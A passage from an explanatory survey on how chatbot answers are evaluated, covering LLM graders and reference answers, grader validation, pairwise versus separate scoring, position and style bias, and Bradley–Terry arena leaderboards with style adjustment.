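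References helped less when answers were harder to match to them. The three graders all gave the same verdict on 86 to 90% of answers to trivia questions, but on only 72 to 75% of answers to TruthfulQA. The students also disagreed more on TruthfulQA. An explanation of why a popular belief is false can take many forms, and the grader has to decide whether a differently worded one means the same as the reference.

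Automated graders can reject good answers even when they have a correct reference. Some graders in the EMBER tests rejected correct answers because they were hedged, although the reference confirmed the fact. GPT-6 Luna, the grader in MKA, sometimes failed work because it expressed the required content in a different form, even though experts accepted it.

Without a reference answer, the grader must rely on its own knowledge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, which found that references reduced grading failures, especially on maths and reasoning. The worst case is a question the grader would get wrong itself, because it then tends to prefer an answer with the same mistake. More careful instructions about tone or length can't fix this.

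A wrong reference answer, such as the faulty key for the pH question, can have the same effect even when the grader knows the chemistry. Comparing the grader with experts may not reveal the problem, because experts who use the same key may make the same mistake. Singh and colleagues reduced this risk by having a second expert review every task and by giving the human raters the original files so they could check the rubric's values.

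Researchers can measure how much a grader depends on its reference by having it judge the same right and wrong answers three times: with no reference, with a correct one, and with a deliberately wrong one. The first round shows what the grader knows. The second shows how much a correct reference improves on that, and the third shows how much harm a wrong one does. Reporting results separately for questions the grader can and can't answer is also useful. When the grader can answer a question but disagrees with the reference, the reference may be wrong, so an expert should review those cases before anyone accepts the verdict.

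### Mistakes that graders share

A panel of automated graders, like a panel of human raters, corrects mistakes only if its members make different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often graders make the same mistakes. It compared two typed decision models, which are cheap graders that write no explanation, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The graders applied the same criteria to material that people had already scored, including essays, chatbot replies and answers to questions.

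From each of seven sets of material with graded scales, the researchers took the 12 cases where a decision model called Jev most confidently disagreed with the human score. Three language models also scored these 84 cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) gave the same wrong score as Jev. If the mistakes had been independent, the expected figure would have been 50.3%, which the researchers calculated from how often each language model gave that score to other material with the same criterion and human score. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the verdicts.

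The second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, showed the same pattern more weakly, at 86.5% compared with an expected 47.9%. On all seven sets, the graders agreed with each other more than with the human scores. A panel's median score was never clearly more accurate than the best single grader's score.

A grader's score counts as wrong here if it differs from the human score, so these errors are less certain than an incorrect pH. Where several people had scored the material, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria don't mention. Some of the shared mistakes could therefore be reasonable readings of the criteria. Either way, a second or third grader adds little new information for a team that wants to predict what experts would say.

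Panels can still help with mistakes that graders don't share. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three models' ratings of how toxic or positive a sentence was, the average deviation from human ratings fell by more than a third. Some graders were harsher and others more lenient, so averaging cancelled out some of the differences. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the effect of one model's biases, including self-preference, but a unanimous panel is weak evidence that a technical claim is true.

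The same problem arises when developers use disagreement among graders to improve a rubric. The method is appealing because unclear criteria should produce conflicting verdicts, and finding them this way requires no expensive human labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested it with five graders from three companies. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts of each rubric on which the graders disagreed most, then compared the graders with each other and with existing human scores.

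The method increased agreement among graders on one of the three datasets, a collection of news summaries, where Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen parts had almost no effect. But agreement with the human experts did not improve. The estimated change in rank correlation was −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a large improvement is unlikely. On medical answers and chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

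A likely explanation is that a vague criterion can be read in several ways, and the rewritten version allows only one. All the graders then use that reading, whether or not the human experts had it in mind. A few human verdicts on the disputed cases would show which reading was intended. Removing disputed criteria may be safer than rewriting them. Han and Kim describe another method that removes them, and it raised agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench.

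### Validating a grader on an expert-labelled sample

Fewer than 8% of studies that used an automated grader explicitly validated it against human judgment, according to an analysis of text-generation papers cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff. The check by Singh and colleagues is a good example to follow and can be adapted to chatbot answers.

The sample should contain answers to the same kinds of question, by the same chatbots, as the real comparison, because results from one chatbot may not apply to another. In GDPval, the GPT-5 grader agreed less closely with experts on strong OpenAI models. Agreement was highest for weak chatbots, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. A sample full of easy cases would therefore overstate how closely the grader matches experts.

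At least two experts (Singh and colleagues used three) should then judge each answer independently, without knowing which chatbot wrote it or what the grader decided. The experts' agreement with each other is the benchmark for the grader. The researchers should report the grader's results on disputed answers separately. Leaving those answers out would make the grader look more accurate than it is, as in the figure Luan and colleagues got from unanimous cases.

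The grader should judge the sample with the same instructions, references and settings it will have in use. If developers adjust the instructions to improve the match, they need a second labelled sample for the final check. Running the grader several times shows how much its verdicts vary by chance.

The results should include the two kinds of mistake separately:

false-pass rate = wrong answers that the grader passes / all wrong answers

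false-fail rate = right answers that the grader fails / all right answers

In MKA, the grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that experts had failed and failed 2.1% of those that experts had passed. The first rate matters most for detecting substantive mistakes, but it can't be seen from the overall error rate of 3.8%. For scores on a scale, the equivalent of reporting the two rates separately is to report the average difference from the experts as well as the correlation.

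These rates affect comparisons between chatbots. Suppose chatbot A answers 90% of questions correctly and chatbot B 80%, and the grader passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. A's measured score is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 87.5%, and B's is 80%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but A still ranks first. Now suppose B's wrong answers are so persuasive that the grader passes 70% of them. B's measured score rises to 90%, putting it ahead of A even though it is less accurate. Researchers therefore need to measure both rates for each chatbot, since a single average would hide the difference between them.

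If the rates are known, a simple formula corrects the measured score:

true share correct = (measured share − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

For B, this gives (0.90 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70 − 0.05), or 80%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated rates, and it becomes very unstable when the grader passes most wrong answers.

The false-pass rate is estimated only from the wrong answers in the sample. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, 200 labelled answers contain only about 20 mistakes, too few for a precise estimate. Adding answers with planted errors, like those used to test human experts, takes less work than labelling a thousand ordinary answers.

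Developers have to repeat the check when they change the grading model, the instructions or the chatbots. They may also need to repeat it when they change nothing, because a company can update a model without changing its name. If they kept a few hundred labelled answers private and regraded them regularly, they could see whether the grader's mistakes had changed.

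## Choosing between two answers or scoring each one alone

A team has to decide whether its raters, human or automated, compare two answers or score each one alone. Two careful studies favour different methods. In one, lawyers recognised better legal work far more reliably when they compared documents in pairs than when they scored each one alone. In the other, a change of style reversed automated graders' pairwise choices almost four times as often as it reversed their separate scores.

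### Lawyers comparing documents

Yang and colleagues built JudgmentBench from 30 tasks typical of large US law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. For each document, the prompt set six qualities to the same level: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or compared each pair. The 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, alternated between the two methods from task to task.

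| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap looks large on the first measure and modest on the second because the rank correlation pools the lawyers' judgments before checking the order. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each choice has a 66.9% chance of being right and the lawyers make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. In the study, the pooled choices put 91% of the pairs in the intended order. For rubric scores, the same calculation raises 54.2% to only 64%, and the average scores in the study put 57% of the pairs in the intended order.

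Having only three levels widens the gap further. Apart from ties, a task scores 1 if the order is perfect, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −0.5 or −1 for anything worse. The correlation of 0.908 therefore fairly describes a panel of 17 lawyers, but a team with one expert per pair should expect something closer to 67%. Adding raters doesn't always help, because the average rubric score settles on whatever the rubric measures, which may not be the intended quality.

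The rubrics separated the levels poorly because documents from different levels usually earned the same score on a given criterion. Yang and colleagues found ties in about three-quarters of these criterion-by-criterion comparisons. When they compared excellent documents with good ones, the excellent document scored higher in 13.3% of comparisons and lower in 11.1%.

When GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics, the points it awarded rose from 9.4 for intermediate documents to 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones. Its deductions also grew, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the net scores were almost flat at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The rubrics deduct points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. GPT-5.4 may have been too harsh, or the "excellent" documents may really have contained more errors. If they did, the deductions were correct but would still count in the study as failures to recover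 the intended order. Deductions don't explain the lawyers' results, which barely changed without them.

### Automated graders and a change of style

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models as graders: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, and the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5. The graders compared pairs of answers by six early chatbots to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, and also scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing answer in each pair in a new style and repeated the grading. They counted the verdict as changed if the rewritten answer won.

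The rewrites were more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the instructions were to keep every fact and mistake unchanged. One answer gave 15 as the number of people who boarded a bus in a puzzle, but the correct number is 38. In the assertive version, this became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus."

Averaged over the four graders, pairwise verdicts changed in 35.5% of cases for assertiveness, 35.2% for wordiness and 34.9% for flattery. The figures for separate scores were 9.0%, 9.3% and 9.7%. These effects are oddly similar for three such different styles. A newer model, o3-mini, did all the rewriting, and it may have made the early chatbots' answers read better whatever the style. The experiment had no neutral rewrite to show how much of the 35% came from that. Most MT-Bench questions also have no answer key, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

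In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 requests with three format rules that a program can check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. When both versions of an answer followed all the rules, the correct verdict was a tie. Graders who scored each version separately gave both the same score 85 to 93% of the time, but they declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of pairwise comparisons, although the instructions allowed ties and told them to judge only the format.

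A grader may change fewer verdicts because style doesn't affect it or because its scale is too coarse to show the effect. Suppose a grader's underlying estimates for two answers are 5.8 and 5.3, which it rounds to scores of 6 and 5. If a confident tone raises the estimate for the weaker answer to 5.9, that answer wins a direct comparison. When the answers are scored separately, both get a 6, and the tie doesn't count as a changed verdict even though tone raised the estimate by the same amount.

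There is some evidence that separate scores are coarse in practice. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites earlier work in which most separate scores for academic papers were 6 or 7. In its own tests, comparing papers had an advantage over rating them separately, but the advantage disappeared after recalibration because it came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from a better ordering of the papers.

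The coarseness of the scoring scale can't explain everything that Tripathi and colleagues found. They also paired an answer that followed all three format rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and then made only the faulty answer assertive. The two large graders became much worse at choosing the better answer in pairs, especially when the other broke only one or two rules. When they scored the answers separately, they still ranked the better one higher about as often as before, which they could not have done if the scale were too coarse to register quality.

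The experiment is therefore good evidence that scoring each answer alone can keep an assertive tone from swaying grades on a clear criterion. It is less certain whether this extends to factual accuracy, because a grader can count paragraphs by reading the answer but has to know some chemistry to see that an acid can't have a pH of 8. Tripathi and colleagues name factual accuracy as a subject for future work.

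### Whether the two findings conflict

In JudgmentBench, the longer document was the one intended to be of higher quality in 99.3% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer document would have picked the intended one far more often than the lawyers did. The lawyers clearly weren't following that rule, but length could still have decided many of their choices.

Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing which document was longer. They kept the excellent document from a pair and generated a new, longer version of the weaker one. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 such pairs. They had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, and now chose it 43.7% of the time. To estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length, the researchers used a simple model:

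share before = 50% + Q + L

share after = 50% + Q − L

L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. L is half the drop, (70.3 − 43.7)/2 = 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 44 to 94%.

The model is based on the assumptions that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. The second assumption is doubtful because the language model that lengthened the weaker documents could have added useful analysis as well as padding. Yang and colleagues don't attribute the 66% entirely to bias, since longer legal documents may naturally tend to be better.

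The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57.0% of the time if both documents were the same length. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the comparison isn't fair because rubric scores may also depend on length, and the follow-up collected only pairwise choices. We can't tell how much of the pairwise advantage would remain if both methods were used on documents of equal length.

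Both studies may well show that putting answers side by side makes differences easier to see, including differences in style. In JudgmentBench, the longer, more detailed document was supposed to win, so sensitivity to length helped graders choose correctly. In the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, the style was either irrelevant or favoured the worse answer, so sensitivity to it made judgments less accurate. The type of grader probably isn't the main reason for the different results, because all eight automated graders that Yang and colleagues tried also did better when comparing pairs. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, favoured the higher level 89.0% of the time in pairs and 46.5% with rubrics.

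"Separate scoring" also differed between the two studies. The lawyers added up points from as many as 26 criteria, while the graders in the other study gave one number for how well an answer followed a few format rules. A long rubric can fail because its criteria don't match the intended quality, so its failure is weak evidence of how well someone could score a single, clearly defined dimension.

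Neither study included planted factual errors, so neither directly shows which method detects them better. The plain and polished versions of true and false answers suggested earlier would allow a direct test. Some raters would choose the more accurate answer from each pair, while others would score the accuracy of each answer alone. If both groups used the same definition of accuracy and the same sources, the results would show which format leads raters to miss more errors.

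### Overall preference or one dimension at a time

Raters can give an overall verdict or judge each dimension, whether they compare answers or score them separately. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches at the Allen Institute for AI in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They studied ScholarQA-CS2, a test in which a language model grades long, cited reports on computer science questions. The model scores how complete and relevant a report is, how many of its claims the citations support, and how many of the citations support their claims.

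Five annotators with advanced degrees ranked three reports per question by overall preference, with ties allowed. In a smaller exercise, they assessed each report on the four dimensions before ranking it. Four annotators did this for questions in or near their own fields, and all five did it for questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often the automated grader's verdict on a dimension matched the experts' overall preference, and how often it matched their judgment of that dimension.

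| Dimension the grader scored | Near their field: overall preference | Near their field: same dimension | Own questions: overall preference | Own questions: same dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Claims supported by citations | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citations that support their claims | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

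The grader agreed with the experts on completeness more than twice as often when they judged it directly as when they gave only an overall preference. Someone with only the overall preferences might have concluded that the grader was useless at assessing completeness. The experts also weighted the dimensions differently. One expert's preferences followed relevance and completeness most closely, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims.

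On overall quality, the grader matched the experts' preferences in 65.0% of 60 comparisons near their fields, but in only 57.3% of 75 comparisons on their own questions. Hwang and colleagues suggest that language models judge more like a general researcher than a specialist. That is plausible, but with so few comparisons, the difference could easily be chance.

A follow-up on relevance offers a little more support. When experts reviewed passages where the grader had disagreed with them, they kept their own verdict about equally often on their own questions and on questions near their fields. But they switched to the grader's verdict more often on questions near their fields, and more often decided that either view was acceptable on their own questions. An expert slightly outside their subject may therefore be persuaded by a confident but mistaken explanation.

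None of the four dimensions covers whether a statement is true regardless of its citation. The study supports asking about each dimension directly, but it doesn't measure how well anyone catches factual errors. Comparing three reports also took longer with the separate dimensions, about 90 minutes instead of 45 to 50 for an overall ranking.

### The order of the answers

In pairwise comparison, a rater may favour an answer because of its place in the pair. Scoring each answer alone avoids this position bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that automated graders gave the first answer an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points. That was 1.23 times the typical difference between systems that researchers were trying to detect, so a team that always showed one chatbot first could mistake the effect of position for better quality.

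The same study still favours pairwise comparison because pairwise verdicts were more repeatable. Its two reliability estimates for these verdicts had lower bounds of 0.82 and 0.93, both above the highest value it found for separate rubric scores, about 0.80. Higher reliability doesn't show which method is more accurate, though.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. An answer that wins both times wins the comparison. If the verdict changes with the order, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends recording a tie or asking a person to decide. Human raters may remember their first verdict, so showing each order to half of them is more practical. This balances the bias across the group but doesn't correct any one person's choice.

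Swapping the order of the two answers doesn't remove a preference for style, because each answer keeps its style in either position. Tripathi and colleagues combined the results from both orders for every pair, and a third of the verdicts still changed after the rewrites.

Order can also affect separate scoring. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that automated graders' rubric scores depended on the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores. When a prompt contained several criteria, their order also changed the results. Running the grader a few times with the options in random order reduced the error for most models.

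### Allowing ties

Yang and colleagues didn't allow ties. They told lawyers to follow a slight preference even if it felt like a coin toss, so that every vote would provide some information. This works well if raters who can't see a real difference choose at random, since their choices cancel out over many votes, but not if they tend to choose the more polished answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls one warning sign the pairwise–pointwise gap, where pairwise verdicts look decisive even though the answers get nearly the same average score when rated separately.

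Allowing ties creates a different problem, because raters disagree about when to use them. The experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues gave the same verdict in only 55.0% of comparisons, counting a tie against a win as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, so the figure probably reflects full credit. In that case, one expert saw a tie and the other a winner in about 28% of comparisons, and they chose opposite winners in about 17%, so much of the disagreement was about whether a difference was big enough to matter.

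When raters compare two answers for factual accuracy, a single tie option doesn't show whether both were correct or both were wrong. Two wrong answers should worry someone who plans to use either chatbot, so a form can offer "both correct" and "both wrong" as separate choices.

### Verdicts that contradict each other

Pairwise choices can also form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen when a rater's standard changes from pair to pair. Suppose A is the most accurate answer, B the most complete and C the best written. A rater might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its completeness, and C over A for its writing. Each choice is reasonable, but we can't tell from the three together which answer is best.

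Tripathi and colleagues looked for such contradictions with two Llama 3 models. When judging overall quality, the smaller model was inconsistent in 10.8% of cases and the larger one in 7.6%. When the models judged only whether answers followed instructions, the figures fell to 8.5% and 6.0%. This fits the idea that a model's standard changes less when it has a single stated criterion.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, a grader compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, so they are closer in quality. SAGE measures how often a verdict changes when the two answers are swapped, and how many of the 30 verdicts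 per question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

| Grader | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts, easy | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |

These models are old, and none of the five newer language models tested by Lukassen and colleagues showed a clear position bias. But the large increase from easy to hard comparisons is likely to matter for any grader. A team choosing between two strong chatbots usually compares answers of similar quality, where verdicts are least stable.

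Feng and colleagues attribute the contradictions to "situational preference", meaning that a grader uses different standards for different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had a grader write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. Inconsistent verdicts fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%.

The evidence for shifting standards is weaker than it looks. Every pair with inconsistent verdicts needs at least one change, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard questions, these pairs account for about 3.75 of the 4.1 changes. Most of the problem is therefore that the grader gives different verdicts on the same pair, which position bias or random variation could cause without any change of standard. A fixed rubric may help simply because the grader has thought about the question before reading the answers.

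A consistent grader can still be wrong. If the fixed rubric for the pH question rewarded numbered steps and a confident conclusion, the grader would choose the wrong answer every time without contradicting itself. Contradictory verdicts show that at least one is wrong, because no consistent ranking can satisfy them all, but a lack of contradictions is only weak evidence that the verdicts are right.

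Feng and colleagues ran the same test on 20 graduate students and found inconsistent verdicts for 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. They conclude that human judgment is an unreliable standard. However, they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so these figures mostly measure disagreement between people and don't show how often one person would contradict their own verdict.

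Separate scores are not a simple check on the pairwise results. GPT-5 Chat's separate scores and pairwise choices favoured the same answer 77.7% of the time on the easy questions, but only 41.5% of the time on the hard ones. Some of the mismatch is probably because the grader gave equal separate scores to answers it could tell apart in a direct comparison.

### Combining the two methods

The simplest combination is to give raters a rubric when they compare two answers. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 205 student scripts from four US law exams, as described in *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers. When GPT-5 graded each script separately using the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, depending on the exam. Without the rubric, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.80. Comparing scripts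 in pairs with the rubric was no better than grading them separately with it.

So the rubric helped, and the choice between pairs and separate grades made little difference, whereas in JudgmentBench the method seemed to matter a great deal. The law exams may have suited rubrics better, because the professor who wrote the rubric also gave the grades that served as the standard. Students' scripts also vary in which legal issues they discuss, which a rubric can easily record. Nagl criticises JudgmentBench for lacking this kind of variation, since its documents got better or worse in all six qualities together. Nagl develops rubric-based graders and acknowledges that this may affect the review's judgments.

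A grader with a rubric can still miss a fatal error, whether comparing two answers or scoring each one alone. The review describes a Polish study in which an examination committee failed three model-written court judgments, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An automated grader that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90. A design that combines both formats therefore needs a separate check for critical errors.

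Raters can also report errors while they compare. In a study of answers to contract law questions, Salinas (2026) had law professors each choose the better answer in 150 to 200 pairs and let them flag either or both answers in a pair as harmful to students. Because flagging was optional, an answer without a flag may be sound, or the professor may not have checked it closely.

A more thorough design would have raters check each answer alone before they compare. For the pH question, a chemist would check each answer separately against the reference, marking the polished answer's conclusion of 8 as wrong and the plain answer's 6.98 as right. The chemist would then see both answers side by side, in random order, and choose the better one separately for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The polished answer could win on clarity, but the choice for accuracy would already be settled by the chemist's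 earlier marks.

The side-by-side step is still useful for accuracy because it shows raters where the answers contradict each other. A rater who accepted a pH of 8 when reading the first answer alone might reconsider after seeing 6.98 in the other. The form should let raters correct their earlier verdicts, but it should also keep the originals and ask for the reason for each change. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the comparison had revealed an error or had only made the more confident answer seem right.

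Little direct evidence supports the full design. Hwang and colleagues had experts assess each report before ranking it, but they didn't use known errors to test whether this improved the rankings. Nagl notes that comparisons with a stated reason for each criterion have not been tested on legal answers. If a team can do only one step, checking each answer separately is the better choice for factual accuracy, because two answers can share a mistake that a comparison would not reveal.

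## From individual choices to a ranking of models

A ranking based on pairwise choices has to account for the strength of each chatbot's opponents, because a chatbot that mostly faced weak rivals would win more often than an equally good one that faced strong rivals. Most chatbot leaderboards do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. One such leaderboard is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the model is quick to compute and easy to extend with other features of the answers.

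### The Bradley–Terry model

Each chatbot gets a single score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on d, which is A's score minus B's:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 400 is a convention from chess ratings that makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives A a 64% chance of winning. This chance depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

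To fit the scores, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. At those values, each chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A beats C in 70 of 100. The first two results suggest gaps of 100 points each, which would give A a 76% chance against C rather than the 70% it achieved, so no set of scores fits all three results exactly. The best fit puts 83 points between A and B and 83 between B and C. It predicts about 62 wins for A against B and 72 against C, for a total of 134, which matches A's actual total.

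The formula does not account for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two solutions, which are to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Chatbot Arena did, or to drop ties.

Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Glicko, a ranking system that e-sports organisers use, gave the most consistent rankings. Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and a new model could look stronger than it was. The main reason is probably that scores based on few comparisons are imprecise, and the models at the top of a list are more likely than the others to have been lucky.

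### What rater error does

The model can't distinguish a question on which B really gave the better answer from one on which the rater made a mistake. Suppose A gives the better answer to 60% of questions, and raters pick the better answer 66% of the time, about as often as the individual lawyers in JudgmentBench did. A wins a vote if its answer is better and the rater is right, or if its answer is worse and the rater is wrong:

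A's share of the votes = 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34 = 53.2%

On the 400-point scale, A's lead shrinks from about 70 points to 22. A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. The number needed to distinguish a share p from a tie at the 95% level is roughly:

votes = 1.96² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

With perfect raters, p is 0.60 and a team needs about 96 votes. With these raters, p is 0.532 and the team needs about 940. Even with 940 votes, the result will be significant only about half the time, because A's share in a sample is as likely to fall below 53.2% as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team needs about 1,900 votes.

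Random mistakes are therefore expensive, but they leave the order of the two chatbots unchanged, and a large public site can collect enough votes to overcome them. A taste that raters share is different. Suppose B's answers are always more polished. When B's answer is better, raters choose it 90% of the time, but when A's is better, they choose it only half the time. They still pick the better answer in 66% of cases (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.90), yet A now loses clearly:

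A's share of the votes = 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 34%

Model A ends up about 115 rating points behind model B, although it gives the better answer more often. The margin of error on A's share of the votes is about 3 percentage points after 940 votes and 0.3 after 94,000. Collecting more votes makes the team more certain of the wrong order without correcting it.

### Subtracting the effect of style

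In 2024, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena tried to remove part of this effect. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group extended the Bradley–Terry model with four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. With the scores written as strengths on a natural-log scale, the model becomes:

log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + g₁ × (difference in length) + g₂ × (difference in headings) + g₃ × (difference in lists) + g₄ × (difference in bold)

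Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The statistical model estimates the strengths and the four style effects together. It can separate them because each chatbot's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the model attributes the extra wins to length. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which predict how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

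In the 2024 votes, the length effect was 0.249 for one standard deviation, or about 43 points on the 400-point scale. This was at least eight times as large as any of the other effects. If A leads B by 100 points and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer, adjusting for length reduces the lead to roughly 57 points and A's predicted share of the votes from 64% to 58%.

After the adjustment, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But the effect of each feature is hard to isolate. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

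The link between length and votes also depends on the question. In Chou, Dunlap and colleagues' *VisionArena* (2024), a collection of votes on questions about images, the length effect was 0.46 for describing a picture, 0.19 for homework problems and 0.20 for coding. Voters may care less about style when they can see that one answer is right and the other wrong. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 Arena went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model as the default on its leaderboard for answers based on web searches, after noticing that style had different effects on those answers.

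### The Compar:IA study

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. It used only votes with a clear winner, and measured the formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary of each answer as it stood when the user voted.

With adjustment for formatting alone, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 20.4% higher odds of winning. Adjusting for length and language as well, on the same votes, reduced the figure to 11.0%. Between two otherwise equal chatbots, the answer with more bold text would win about 55% of the time by the first estimate and 53% by the second. More varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, and greater length with 8.3% higher odds.

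Small effects on single votes can move a chatbot many places in a crowded ranking. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the site's own style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

The adjusted order isn't necessarily more accurate just because many people would find it more believable, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes. One is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the votes and the test put the models in the same order.

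| Test | Models compared | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

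Adjusting for style lowered the correlation in 13 of the 14 comparisons. All the 95% confidence intervals for the changes include zero, so the study doesn't show that adjustment made the rankings worse. The comparisons also share the same votes and many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But there is no clear sign that adjustment brought the rankings closer to the tests, as it should have if style were mostly a distraction from ability. The comparison with the Epoch index, the broadest of the seven, leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether their large moves were justified.

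### What adjustment can remove and what it can't find

One explanation for these results is that useful detail makes answers longer. In the pH question, an answer that accounts for the hydrogen ions from water is likely to be longer than one that applies the textbook formula. If better chatbots regularly include such details, the adjustment will remove some of the credit they earned for better answers. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024 and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can both improve and lengthen an answer.

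Votes alone don't show how much of the length effect is bias. Experiments can get closer to an answer. JudgmentBench, for example, reversed which document was longer. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that arenas show users the same content with randomly varied formatting to measure how much the formatting itself affects votes.

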